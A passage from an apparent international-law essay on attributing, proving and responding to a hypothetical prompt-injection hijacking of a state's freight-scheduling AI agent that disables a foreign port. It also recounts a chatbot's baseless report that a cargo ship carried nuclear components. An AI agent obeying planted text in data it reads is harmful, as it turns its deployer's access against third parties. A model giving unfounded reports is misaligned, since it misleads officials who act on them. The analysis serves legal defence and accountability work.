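|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | Port access logs, network traffic, the agent's log of its actions | The port operator, the data centre in C, A's ministry |
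| Someone took it over | Instruction logs, records of how its keys were used, saved copies of its model and memory | A's ministry, the company that supplies the model |
| Who took it over | The edit history of the shipping record, account and payment details, relay traffic | The company that runs the shipping database, hosting companies in several countries |
| That person's tie to a state | Orders, contracts, payments, personnel files | B, and any intelligence service that has intercepted them |

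D controls only the port's own logs. Chatham House's *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026) points out that technology and hosting companies control much of the infrastructure that proxies use, and calls for formal arrangements that give these companies clear obligations and protection from liability. Such arrangements would help D, because a data centre has little reason to keep old traffic records for a foreign port and may worry about being sued if it hands them over.

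Comparing records is often more useful than reading one. If the port recorded 400 commands from the agent and the agent's log contains none, either somebody deleted the entries or a thief used the ministry's key and the agent never acted. If the log contains the commands, and the planted text appears just before the first of them, a takeover is much more likely. The agent's own explanation of its behaviour deserves less weight, because the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced the action.

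A better test is to run a saved copy of the model and its memory on an isolated machine, with and without the planted text. If the agent attacks a simulated port in 160 of 200 runs with the text and in none without it, the text almost certainly caused the attack. But the ministry has to save the copy before it repairs the agent, and officials will want to wipe the memory and restart because freight is piling up.

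In *Responsabilidad internacional del Estado ante armas autónomas y ciberoperaciones*, Rodríguez Bustamante (2026) argues that the main difficulty with autonomous systems is proof, not missing law. He proposes technical traceability, from design through deployment to use, as an additional standard. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) turn a similar idea into a score. A system gets zero for auditing if no log of its individual actions survives, and full marks if the deployer keeps logs of those actions that a body outside the deploying unit can review. Outside review is especially valuable after a hijacking, because either an intruder with full access or a dishonest ministry could rewrite logs that only the ministry holds.

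### False claims of hijacking

Suppose A's ministry fakes a hijacking by paying a freelancer to plant text in a shipping record, letting its own agent read the text, and then publishing the log. The log is authentic, and a test on the saved copy of the agent confirms that the text caused the attack. Only A's claim that it did not consent is false. Even good logs of the agent's behaviour cannot expose that lie, so investigators have to find out who wrote the text and who paid for it.

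A cruder fake, in which the ministry invents the planted text after the attack, is easier to catch. If the model's provider keeps its own record of what the agent sent to the model, that record won't contain the text.

A deployer's conduct after an incident is also evidence. In November 1946 Albania protested strongly to the United Nations about the British ships that had swept the mines, but not about the minelaying, although mines laid without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Nor did Albania investigate the explosions, although Greece set up a commission to do so. The International Court of Justice thought this behaviour hard to reconcile with Albania's claim not to have known about the mines.

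By the same reasoning, a ministry that says someone hijacked its agent should preserve the agent's memory, show D the records and try to find out who edited the shipping data. If it wipes the server that evening and never investigates, its claim becomes less believable but could still be true, since officials also destroy evidence out of embarrassment or haste.

### Who has to prove what

The Articles on State Responsibility contain no rules of evidence. *Error 404* (Shrivastava, 2022) explains that the International Court of Justice generally requires the party that asserts a fact to prove it. If D claims B ordered the attack, D must prove it.

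When A says that someone hijacked its agent, the burden of proof depends on the claim or defence being made. If D accuses A of the attack, D must prove that A's officials used the agent to carry it out. A's answer is mainly a denial, so D keeps the burden, though A's ownership of the agent calls for an explanation. If A instead pleads force majeure, it should have to prove the facts behind that excuse. If A brings its own claim against B, it must prove both the hijacking and B's role in it. Evidence that a hijacking is a realistic possibility could therefore be enough for A to defeat D's claim but not to win its own claim against B.

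Chen and colleagues find no rule in present law that requires the state whose infrastructure launched a cyber operation to prove that it was not responsible. Some writers would reverse the burden of proof in this way because that state has better access to the facts. Reversing it would work badly for a hijacked agent. C and A would have to prove their innocence, but B would not, because none of its infrastructure appears in the trace.

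Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty provision that would put much of the burden of proof on states that deploy autonomous cyber weapons. To avoid responsibility, a state would have to show that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed parameters, which it might be able to do if the weapon was hijacked. It would also have to show that the weapon exceeded a threshold for human control when it was deployed. On a scale from 0 to 1, with weights they call illustrative, the threshold is 0.98 if a possible target is wholly civilian. No system in the study reaches that threshold, including a hypothetical well-governed one that scores 0.91. A state that deployed one of these systems where a possible target was wholly civilian could therefore not use the exception, even if it proved beyond doubt that someone had hijacked the weapon.

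### How certain a court must be

International courts have no uniform standard of proof. Chen and colleagues describe four standards that scholars have identified. Proof "beyond reasonable doubt" excludes any rational doubt, "clear and convincing" evidence makes a fact highly probable, a "preponderance" of the evidence makes it more likely than not, and "prima facie" evidence is enough unless the other side rebuts it.

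The International Court of Justice requires more certainty for graver charges. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain relied on a naval officer, Lieutenant-Commander Kovacic, who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships at Šibenik. He also said that the ships had left about four days before the explosions and returned a few days after them. The Court sent two experts to Šibenik to check the evidence. It concluded that even if Kovacic had seen everything he described, this did not prove that the ships had laid mines off Albania, because a charge "of such exceptional gravity" required more certainty.

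In *Bosnian Genocide* the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence that a state had committed genocide, and applied the same standard to attribution. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. D would probably need less evidence to prove that B closed a port for a week than to prove that B used armed force and killed dock workers. D therefore has a reason not to plead the most serious charge the facts might support.

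D's task is harder because it must prove four facts. If D is 90 per cent sure of each fact, given the ones before it, it is about 66 per cent sure of all four. At 80 per cent each, that falls to about 41 per cent, so the case as a whole is more likely to be wrong than right. Courts do not calculate this way, but four fairly strong findings can still make a weak case. The best evidence proves several facts at once, such as an intercepted message in which an officer of B tells the contractors to put the text in A's shipping data.

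Outside court, D must decide for itself whether it knows enough to act. According to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view is that the more severe the planned response, the stronger the evidence should be. The European members of their group think international law sets no particular standard and leaves the state to bear the risk of a mistake. The Chinese members think some minimum must exist but doubt that anyone can define it. According to Shrivastava, the United States holds that judicial standards do not apply when a state acts as its own judge. The International Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 05* uses the Tallinn Manual's test of what a reasonable state would do in the circumstances. For a hijacked agent, a reasonable state would at least ask the deployer for its logs before accusing it.

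### When a court may infer the facts

B holds most of the evidence about its own contractors and will not hand it over. *Corfu Channel* offers D some help. The International Court of Justice held that Albania's control over its waters did not shift the burden of proof. But because such control often leaves a victim state unable to obtain direct evidence, the court said the victim should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt, and they are especially persuasive when a series of linked facts leads logically to a single conclusion.

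Many of those facts concerned Albania's own behaviour. Its forces had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946, it insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass, and its lookout posts had orders to report every movement in the channel. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* expresses doubt that indirect evidence could ever establish a state's responsibility, and considers the evidence in this case too weak for a charge affecting a state's honour. Under that view, the more evidence a state kept to itself, the less likely it would be to be held responsible.

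The judgment is of limited help to D because the Court inferred only that Albania knew about the mines. Britain also asked the Court to infer that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia, because the two countries were allies and, Britain claimed, Yugoslavia was the only neighbouring state with mines of that type. The Court refused because it found no proof that Yugoslavia had such mines and would not infer participation in a crime from a treaty of friendship. D may similarly find it easier to show that B knew what its contractors were doing than that B told them to do it.

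Withholding documents does not automatically count against a state either. In *Bosnian Genocide*, Serbia blacked out parts of its Supreme Defence Council records, and Bosnia asked the Court to reverse the burden of proof on attribution. The Court declined to order complete copies and pointed out that Bosnia had extensive evidence from the Yugoslavia tribunal. D has no comparable tribunal evidence about its port, so it has a stronger argument for an inference than Bosnia did.

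Suppose the contractors work in a building owned by B's interior ministry, the attack begins an hour after a minister threatens D over a tariff, and the ministry doubles their fee the following week. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together they are good evidence that B ordered the attack. In 2017 Stockburger suggested that customary law might be moving towards a test under which circumstances such as location, shared motives, technical capacity and influence would be enough for attribution, without proof of effective control. Shrivastava rejects this suggestion, partly because it relies mainly on three public accusations by the United States. D can use such circumstances as evidence, but it must still prove an order or control.

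D might also break into the contractors' computers to look for the order. Britain did something similar when it swept the Albanian minefield without permission, cut 22 mines and took two to Malta for examination. The Court condemned the sweep but relied on the evidence from it. Chen and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether a state may use unlawfully obtained evidence outside court. The Chinese members say in principle it should not, while the Europeans say it may but must answer separately for the intrusion.

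### Attacks from government networks

An outsider can take over a government server without anyone noticing, whereas a warship that shells a port almost certainly has its own navy on board. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts agreed that an indication that an operation came from a state's territory or infrastructure "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute it to that state, and that accusations should be substantiated. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 is a little firmer, and calls origin in government infrastructure "usually insufficient evidence".

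Tracing an attack to a state's network provides some evidence that the state was responsible. In *Scenario 05*, investigators trace part of an attack to the network of a foreign army's general staff. The International Cyber Law Toolkit considers this insufficient on its own, but would give it more weight if the network were unusually secure and the activity substantial and systematic. The investigators then identify two of the attackers as military intelligence officers. The Toolkit would attribute those officers' acts to their state, although the state insists that they acted on their own outside working hours. This attribution may be premature, since the officers' rank does not show that they acted in an official capacity.

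Government origin is even weaker evidence when the attacker is an agent like the freight scheduler, which constantly reads text from foreign shipping companies. Any of them could have influenced it without entering the ministry's network. An agent on an isolated military network is harder for outsiders to reach, so D could more reasonably suspect the state that runs it.

### Public accusations without a legal finding

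Governments increasingly accuse other states of cyber operations in joint or coordinated statements, usually without naming the rule they think the accused state broke. One explanation is that influential states, above all the United States and the United Kingdom, prefer to leave the law vague because they run cyber operations of their own, and any standard they set for others would apply to them. This is plausible, but accusers also face legal obstacles. They must satisfy the control tests without an agreed standard of proof, and no international court can hear the case unless the accused state has consented.

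A joint statement signed by many governments may also be weaker evidence than it appears. If twelve governments accuse B after reading the same intelligence report from D, a court has only one source. The International Court of Justice treats material from a single source with caution.

The accusers do not have to publish their evidence. Chen and colleagues found no government that accepts a legal duty to do so, although Russia has said that states should not blame one another publicly without technical evidence. Secrecy is riskier than usual when the suspect is an agent's deployer, because the deployer may hold records that would show the accusation is mistaken. If D publishes only its conclusion that A attacked the port, A can do little but deny it, whereas the times and a sample of the commands would let A look for the planted text.

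### Proving three levels of attribution separately

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (October 2026) sets a separate test for each of three levels of attribution. The technical test requires several independent forensic clues that point to the same state. The operational test requires a documented authorisation that identifies the unit or commander that configured and activated the system. The command test is met if the commander who authorised the system knew, or should have known, what kind of acts it would carry out and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use.

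In the port case, each level can lead to a different state. The network traffic leads to a server in C, the deployment authorisation is in the files of A's ministry, and the official who ordered the attack works for B. Keeping the levels separate should stop D from accusing C or A of attacking the port on the basis of a correct finding about C's server or A's paperwork.

However, the proposal applies to B only if "commander" means the person who ordered the attack. Read literally, the command test concerns whoever authorised the deployment, here an official in A who did not know the agent would attack anything.

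None of the levels covers the takeover, so D could answer all three questions correctly and still not know how an official in B took command of A's agent. A simple fix would be to ask the operational question twice, once about who deployed the agent and once about whose instruction it was carrying out when it disabled the port.

The command test also requires more than the law of state responsibility does. It comes from the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, where it determines whether a superior is guilty of subordinates' crimes. An officer's act is attributable to B even if no commander knew about it. If the act was carried out by contractors, a commander's failure to supervise them does not by itself make it attributable to B.

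The documents the proposal requires are rarely public, as its own examples show. No public authorisation record exists for Stuxnet, NotPetya or Volt Typhoon. The proposal finds strong technical evidence for Stuxnet. It treats the technical question as resolved for NotPetya, the malware that caused an estimated 10 billion dollars of damage in 2017, based on an American indictment that listed reused code and shared infrastructure. A court would want the evidence behind that indictment, since the International Court of Justice gave no weight to charges merely because they appeared in the Yugoslavia tribunal's indictments. The technical evidence is weak for Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure that the United States attributes to China.

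Under *Corfu Channel*, D can prove B's order from circumstantial evidence, as long as that evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. If D had to produce a document showing the order, it would almost never succeed, because states do not publish their orders for covert operations and B may have given its order by telephone.

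## Reparation, shared responsibility and lawful responses

Once State D can prove its case, it can demand under the Articles that each responsible state stop its own wrongful act if the act is continuing, offer assurances against repetition if the circumstances call for them, and make full reparation. These duties arise from the breach itself, so State B owes them before any court has ruled.

### Stopping the act and repairing the harm

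Article 30 covers the first two duties. If State B sends its contractors home but their text is still in the agent's memory, the act continues, and B has to remove the text or tell State A where to find it. State C has to end its own inaction by disconnecting the agent. If the agent is already offline, C has nothing left to stop, but State D could still ask C to promise that someone will answer foreign warnings at weekends.

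In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held that reparation must "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". Restitution comes first where it is possible, so B should return the stolen keys and restore any deleted booking records of which it had kept copies. Compensation covers the remaining financial loss. Satisfaction, such as an apology, addresses harm that money does not repair. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the British prime minister apologised, although no British aircraft had fired the missiles.

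### Several states and one loss

Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may hold each of them responsible. It may not recover more compensation than the damage it suffered, and a state that pays keeps any right it has to claim from the others. If the ministries of A and B had jointly instructed the agent to close the port, D could bring a claim against either state.

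Nauru sued Australia alone over phosphate lands that Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had administered together. The ICJ let the claim proceed. Australia settled without formally accepting responsibility, and the other two states later contributed to the payment.

In the port case the states committed different breaches, so the text of Article 47, which refers to "the same internationally wrongful act", does not quite cover it. Each state owes reparation under Article 31 for the injury its own breach caused. D still cannot recover the same loss twice, because a loss that one state has made good no longer needs repairing.

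A state cannot normally reduce the compensation it owes because someone else also caused the harm. The Commission found no support in practice for such a reduction unless the victim was at fault. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had to compensate Britain in full even though an unknown party had laid the mines.

Under Article 39, a tribunal must take account of any wilful or negligent contribution to the injury by the injured state, or by a person or company for which it is claiming. If the port's operator ignored advice in April to limit what outside agents could change in its booking system, D keeps its claim but may receive less. The Articles give no formula for the reduction. C can make this argument more convincingly than B, because C, like the operator, was only careless, whereas B deliberately exploited the weakness it would be complaining about.

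### The 100-million-dollar loss under three findings

In the same example, the port loses a million dollars an hour, D notifies C at hour 6, and a diligent C would have disconnected the agent at hour 10. This time C does nothing until hour 100. The table shows the most each state could owe, in millions of dollars. The last column shows the amounts if a tribunal deducts 20 per cent for the port's carelessness.

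| Finding | B owes up to | C owes up to | D can collect in total | After a 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone is responsible | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| B is responsible for the operation and C for failing to stop it | 100 | 90 | 100 | 80 |
| D cannot attribute the attack to any state, but C failed to stop it | 0 | 90 | 90 | 72 |

Under the second finding, D could recover the full 100 million from B, or 90 million from C and the remaining 10 million from B, but it could not recover 100 million from B and another 90 million from C. If the tribunal also found that A had breached a duty by leaving a known weakness open, A might owe up to 100 million as well, because its carelessness contributed to the damage from the first hour, but D's total would stay the same.

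The third finding is close to *Corfu Channel*. C will think it unfair, because it pays for nine-tenths of the loss from an attack that somebody else carried out and has nobody to recover the money from. But the alternative is to leave that loss with D, which is even less to blame.

C has a better argument on causation, which is that the contractors might have hijacked another agent instead. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court faced a similar uncertainty over Srebrenica, where Dutch peacekeepers had denied male refugees the option of staying in a United Nations compound. Staying would have given the men a 10 per cent chance of escaping the killers, and the court held the Netherlands liable for that lost chance. If disconnecting the agent had a 50 per cent chance of ending the attack, the same approach would reduce C's liability to 45 million. The ICJ awarded no compensation when it faced the same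 kind of uncertainty in *Bosnian Genocide*. C could therefore owe 90 million, 45 million or nothing for the same omission, depending on the tribunal's approach.

### What the Guiding Principles would add

*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) proposes that if several states contribute to an indivisible injury, each owes full reparation unless its contribution was negligible. An injury is divisible to the extent that one state's breach was both necessary and sufficient to cause a particular part of it. B alone would therefore be responsible for the port's first 10 million dollars of loss, and B and C would share responsibility for the other 90 million. These sums match the table, but C's 90 million would follow from a stated rule instead of an inference from one old judgment.

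The Commission never clearly accepted this rule. Its commentary warns against carelessly importing from domestic law the concept of "joint and several" liability, which lets a claimant collect the full sum from any one wrongdoer. Nollkaemper and colleagues reply that victims have little access to international courts and may be able to sue only one of the states involved.

Practice is inconsistent. The commission that handled claims after the 1990 invasion of Kuwait held Iraq liable in full for losses that the trade embargo had also caused. But when Belgium sent an asylum seeker to inhumane detention in Greece, the European Court of Human Rights divided the compensation and ordered Belgium to pay considerably more than Greece. The drafters chose not to separate existing law from their own development of it, so D can cite the rule as a good argument but not as settled law.

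The Principles also require a responsible state to use its influence to make the others stop. This would help if C's courts were slow, because C would have to press A to switch off the agent in the meantime. A state that pays in full could recover a share from the others, based partly on fault and foreseeability. B should bear nearly all of the loss on that basis, but C would find it as hard to collect from B as D had. In effect, the proposal makes the careless host, rather than the victim, bear the risk that the attacker cannot be identified or will not pay.

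*On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020) objects that the Principles complicate matters further. That criticism concerns the principle on a single wrongful act, which Article 47 already covers, but the rules on separate breaches fill a gap.

Even with a good claim, D may have trouble finding a court. If B has not accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, the Court will not decide a case against C in which B's responsibility is the very subject matter. In 1995 it refused to decide Portugal's claim against Australia over East Timor because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not accepted its jurisdiction. The Court would probably also refuse to decide a claim that C knowingly assisted B's wrongful act. It should be able to decide a claim that C ignored a warning without ruling on B's responsibility, so D might do better with that less serious claim.

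### Responding while the agent is running

Compensation may take years, and the port is losing a million dollars an hour. The first step is to revoke the agent's access on the port's own network, which needs no legal justification. D can also use retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as limiting diplomatic relations or withdrawing voluntary aid. It may do this to any state involved without first establishing that the state did anything wrong.

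Often that will be enough. But the agent may have locked the port's staff out, and D's engineers may want to delete it from the server in C or disrupt the contractors' computers in B. Either operation can violate another state's sovereignty, so D would need one of three justifications.

### Countermeasures

As a countermeasure against B, D could freeze government assets, suspend landing rights under a treaty or interrupt the contractors' machines, but only to make B stop and repair the harm. D may not use force, violate basic human rights or breach the inviolability of diplomats. The measures must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

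D must first call on B to comply. Normally it must also announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate, but it can skip both when it needs to act urgently to preserve its rights. Stroppa points out in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* that D must still make the initial demand in urgent cases. In the port case, the demand could be a two-line message, followed by action within minutes. If B ends its breach and the dispute goes to a tribunal that can bind both sides, D must suspend its countermeasures.

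The response must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights involved. D does not have to respond in kind. It could reasonably suspend cargo flights from B while the port is closed, but could not wipe B's customs database, which might be impossible to restore.

Choosing the target is harder when the attacker used somebody else's agent. The Commission's commentary in *Countermeasures* emphasises that only the responsible state is a lawful target. B's wrong does not release D from its obligations to A or C, so D cannot justify deleting A's agent on C's server as a countermeasure against B. D can take countermeasures against A or C only if that state has breached an obligation of its own, for example if C is bound by due diligence and has ignored the notice. However, if D suspends flights from B and a company in C goes bankrupt as a side effect,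 C can complain only if D has infringed one of C's own rights.

D also bears the risk of error. According to the same commentary, a state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril" if its view of the wrong is mistaken. Suppose D follows the trail to A's ministry, concludes in good faith that A attacked it, and freezes A's assets. D has then committed a wrongful act against another victim of the same operation. A may demand reparation and, if D refuses, take its own countermeasures, and B would benefit from that conflict.

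If D lacks the skill to act, it may want an ally to do so. The Commission called countermeasures by non-injured states controversial and left open whether they are lawful.

Chatham House notes that state practice and case law have not worked out the general conditions in much detail, and that arguments about them have resurfaced over cyberspace. Some want strict compliance with the conditions because of the risk of escalation. Hijacked agents strengthen their case because the most obvious suspect is often innocent.

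### Necessity

Necessity is D's best argument for disabling a server in C before C has had a fair chance to respond, because it does not depend on anyone having done wrong. Under Article 25, D must face a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, and breaking its obligation must be the only way to protect that interest. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which D owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. D cannot plead necessity if the obligation excludes it, or if D contributed to the situation, though the Commission's commentary requires that contribution to be substantial.

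Suppose the port receives most of D's insulin, hospitals will run out at hour 30, and C says it cannot obtain a court order before hour 70. If D cannot regain control of the port from its own side, it has a strong case for disabling the server. The case fails if the server also runs C's emergency telephone system, if D could have blocked the agent's connection, or if C was ready to disconnect the agent within the hour. Financial loss alone would be a weak basis for the plea, since losing 100 million dollars may ruin a port without threatening an essential interest of the country.

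D should still expect a demand for compensation. A successful plea excuses the breach but does not rule out compensation for material loss, so the data centre's other customers may be able to claim through C. D also bears the risk of having misjudged the danger.

Support for necessity in cyberspace is fairly limited. Stroppa lists France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland as including it in their positions. The Tallinn Manual reports that its experts could not agree on whether necessity can ever justify force, and France says it cannot.

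### Self-defence

An idle port is probably not an armed attack, so it would not justify force in self-defence. Suppose instead that the agent drives cranes into fuel tanks and kills 60 people. If D can attribute this to B, D may use force against B, but only as much as it needs to end the attack, and only during the attack or soon afterwards. Force is unnecessary if D can end the attack by cutting a cable.

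Self-defence gives D no right to use force against A's ministry, which did not attack it. Whether D may use force on C's territory is disputed. Most of the Tallinn experts would let D act on the territory of a host that is unable or unwilling to stop an armed attack by a non-state group. C would be neither if it responded when contacted and disconnected the server. A minority of the experts would require C's consent or the Security Council's authorisation. In 2004 the ICJ described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another, but Stroppa lists Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States as accepting it against non-state actors in cyberspace.

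| D's response | Against B, the hijacker's state | Against A, the deployer | Against C, the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Countermeasures | Yes, if the attack is attributable to B | Only for A's own breach | Only for C's own breach |
| Necessity | Yes, if its conditions are met | Yes, even if A did no wrong | Yes, even if C did no wrong |
| Self-defence | Yes, if there is an armed attack attributable to B | No | Disputed, and only if C cannot or will not stop an armed attack |

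### Letting software respond

An agent can do serious damage before an official reads the first alert, so governments are tempted to let software respond to the attack. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that a strict reading of proportionality would reward whoever strikes first. He would give the victim state some latitude if it had taken feasible precautions, such as mapping an adversary's networks beforehand, using a second system to monitor the responding software, helping to repair unintended damage and regularly reviewing the software's performance. He acknowledges that the duty to take these precautions is partly a proposal.

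Stroppa is much more sceptical. She argues that software cannot judge whether an operation is a wrongful act or an armed attack, attribute it legally to a state, weigh proportionality or recognise when to stop. Necessity also requires a political decision about which interests are essential. She would therefore let software act alone only where the response is clearly lawful retorsion.

Her claim that programmers cannot encode qualitative judgements was fair for rule-based defences, but it is dated now that agents built on language models routinely weigh reports and context. Her objection about evidence holds up better. Even an excellent system with access only to the port's traffic would identify A's agent and C's server, not B. Margulies's latitude would not help, because it concerns how strongly D responds, not whether D has the right target.

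Even retorsion carries risks. Stroppa suggests that software might gain access to an adversary's network and leave officials to decide whether to use it. On the French view of sovereignty, the unauthorised access would itself be a violation. The defending agent also reads what the attacker sends, so B could plant text that turns it against a fourth country, which would make D the deployer of a hijacked agent.

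A machine can still be dangerous with a person in charge if that person trusts it. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) recounts a CNN report that American military analysts used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the boarding had gone ahead without a valid legal basis, the chatbot's mistake would not have excused the United States.

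### The American and Chinese incident channel

Direct contact between governments could prevent some of these errors. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text to "AI incidents", but they mean the same thing, because SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

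The announcements established very little about how the channel would work, and neither government's sentence on it defines an incident. Huxiu described the channel that month as still a concept, with no agreement on who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security or whether one side can set the reporting threshold alone. Based on the dates, the article also suggests that the cargo ship incident led to the channel, but neither government has connected the two.

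Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. If an agent were hijacked, that habit would be most valuable between the deployer and the injured state. If somebody turned an American agent against a Chinese port, Washington could say within minutes that it had lost control, send the logs and switch the agent off before Beijing chose a countermeasure. If one of the two governments had done the hijacking, it would presumably deny it, but the other could still use the call to make the demand that must come before countermeasures. A host such as C would not be on the call, so somebody would have to contact it separately.
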